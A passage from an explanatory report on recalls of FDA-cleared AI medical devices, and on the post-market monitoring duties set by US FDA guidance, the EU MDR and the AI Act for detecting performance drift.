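*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) were involved in a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events, and delays or losses of function for 44.

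Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall. But first recalls were still concentrated in the first year in an analysis that allowed for the length of follow-up. An estimated 3.4% of devices had their first recall in that year, and another 3.1% in the next two years combined.

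Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This is a good argument for testing before sale, but it doesn't prove that missing tests caused the recalls. The researchers relied on public summaries, which may leave out studies the FDA saw. Among the recalled devices, those with prospective validation had about as many recalls each (2.0) as those tested only on existing data (1.9).

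Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another explanation is that large companies sell more units and have more staff looking for faults. A poor monitor can have no recalls if nobody checks it for problems. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, although makers would often use such updates to fix a drifting model.

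The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, although the researchers had taken them from the FDA's own database.

### Post-market duties in the United States

Every device maker must report incidents, but measuring accuracy after sale is mostly a recommendation. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, which advises that makers should generally have a plan to identify and respond to changes in performance. The FDA can impose stronger duties on particular products through special controls, and it expects makers that use a PCCP to monitor safety and effectiveness as they release updates.

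In its 2025 request for comment, the FDA acknowledged that most evaluation of AI devices relies on existing data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asked which measures companies and hospitals track, where the data come from, what triggers further evaluation and how they respond when performance drops. It was particularly interested in methods already in large-scale clinical use. The FDA stressed that the request did not propose any policy. Comments closed on December 1, 2025.

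The agency has since done more to seek views than to set rules. In August 2026, it again asked for views on monitoring after sale, in a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Its most practical step came in December, when, as Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, it contracted for a system to track how AI devices perform after release. More than 1,600 such devices now have authorization, and until now regulators have had no central way to follow them. The system's usefulness will depend largely on whether it collects confirmed diagnoses, because regulators could not distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a fall in prevalence using only counts of alerts and complaints.

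### Post-market duties in the European Union

European law is more specific about what the maker must do after sale. The MDR requires every maker to have a post-market surveillance system that actively collects data on how its device performs. The maker must update a safety report at least every two years for a class IIa monitor, and at least every year for a class IIb or III monitor. The notified body can examine these reports. The maker must generally also keep collecting clinical evidence from patients, or justify not doing so.

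Makers must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration in health. The definition includes incidents that lead to harm indirectly, so it can cover a missed diagnosis that delays treatment. Someone still has to connect the harm with the device, which is as difficult in Europe as in the United States.

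The MDR also requires a trend report when less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe and could affect the balance of benefit and risk. Trend reporting could reveal a surge of false alerts that annoyed users and doctors, but it is much less likely to reveal a loss of sensitivity, because people rarely complain about missed alerts.

From August 2028, the AI Act will require makers of high-risk AI devices to collect and analyze performance data throughout the product's life, which they can do as part of their existing surveillance plan. If a model keeps learning after release, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not need a new one, much as under a PCCP. Monitoring performance as well as incidents, as the Act requires, is a better way to detect drift than waiting for complaints, but the Act does not specify how many users who received no alert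 a maker must check.
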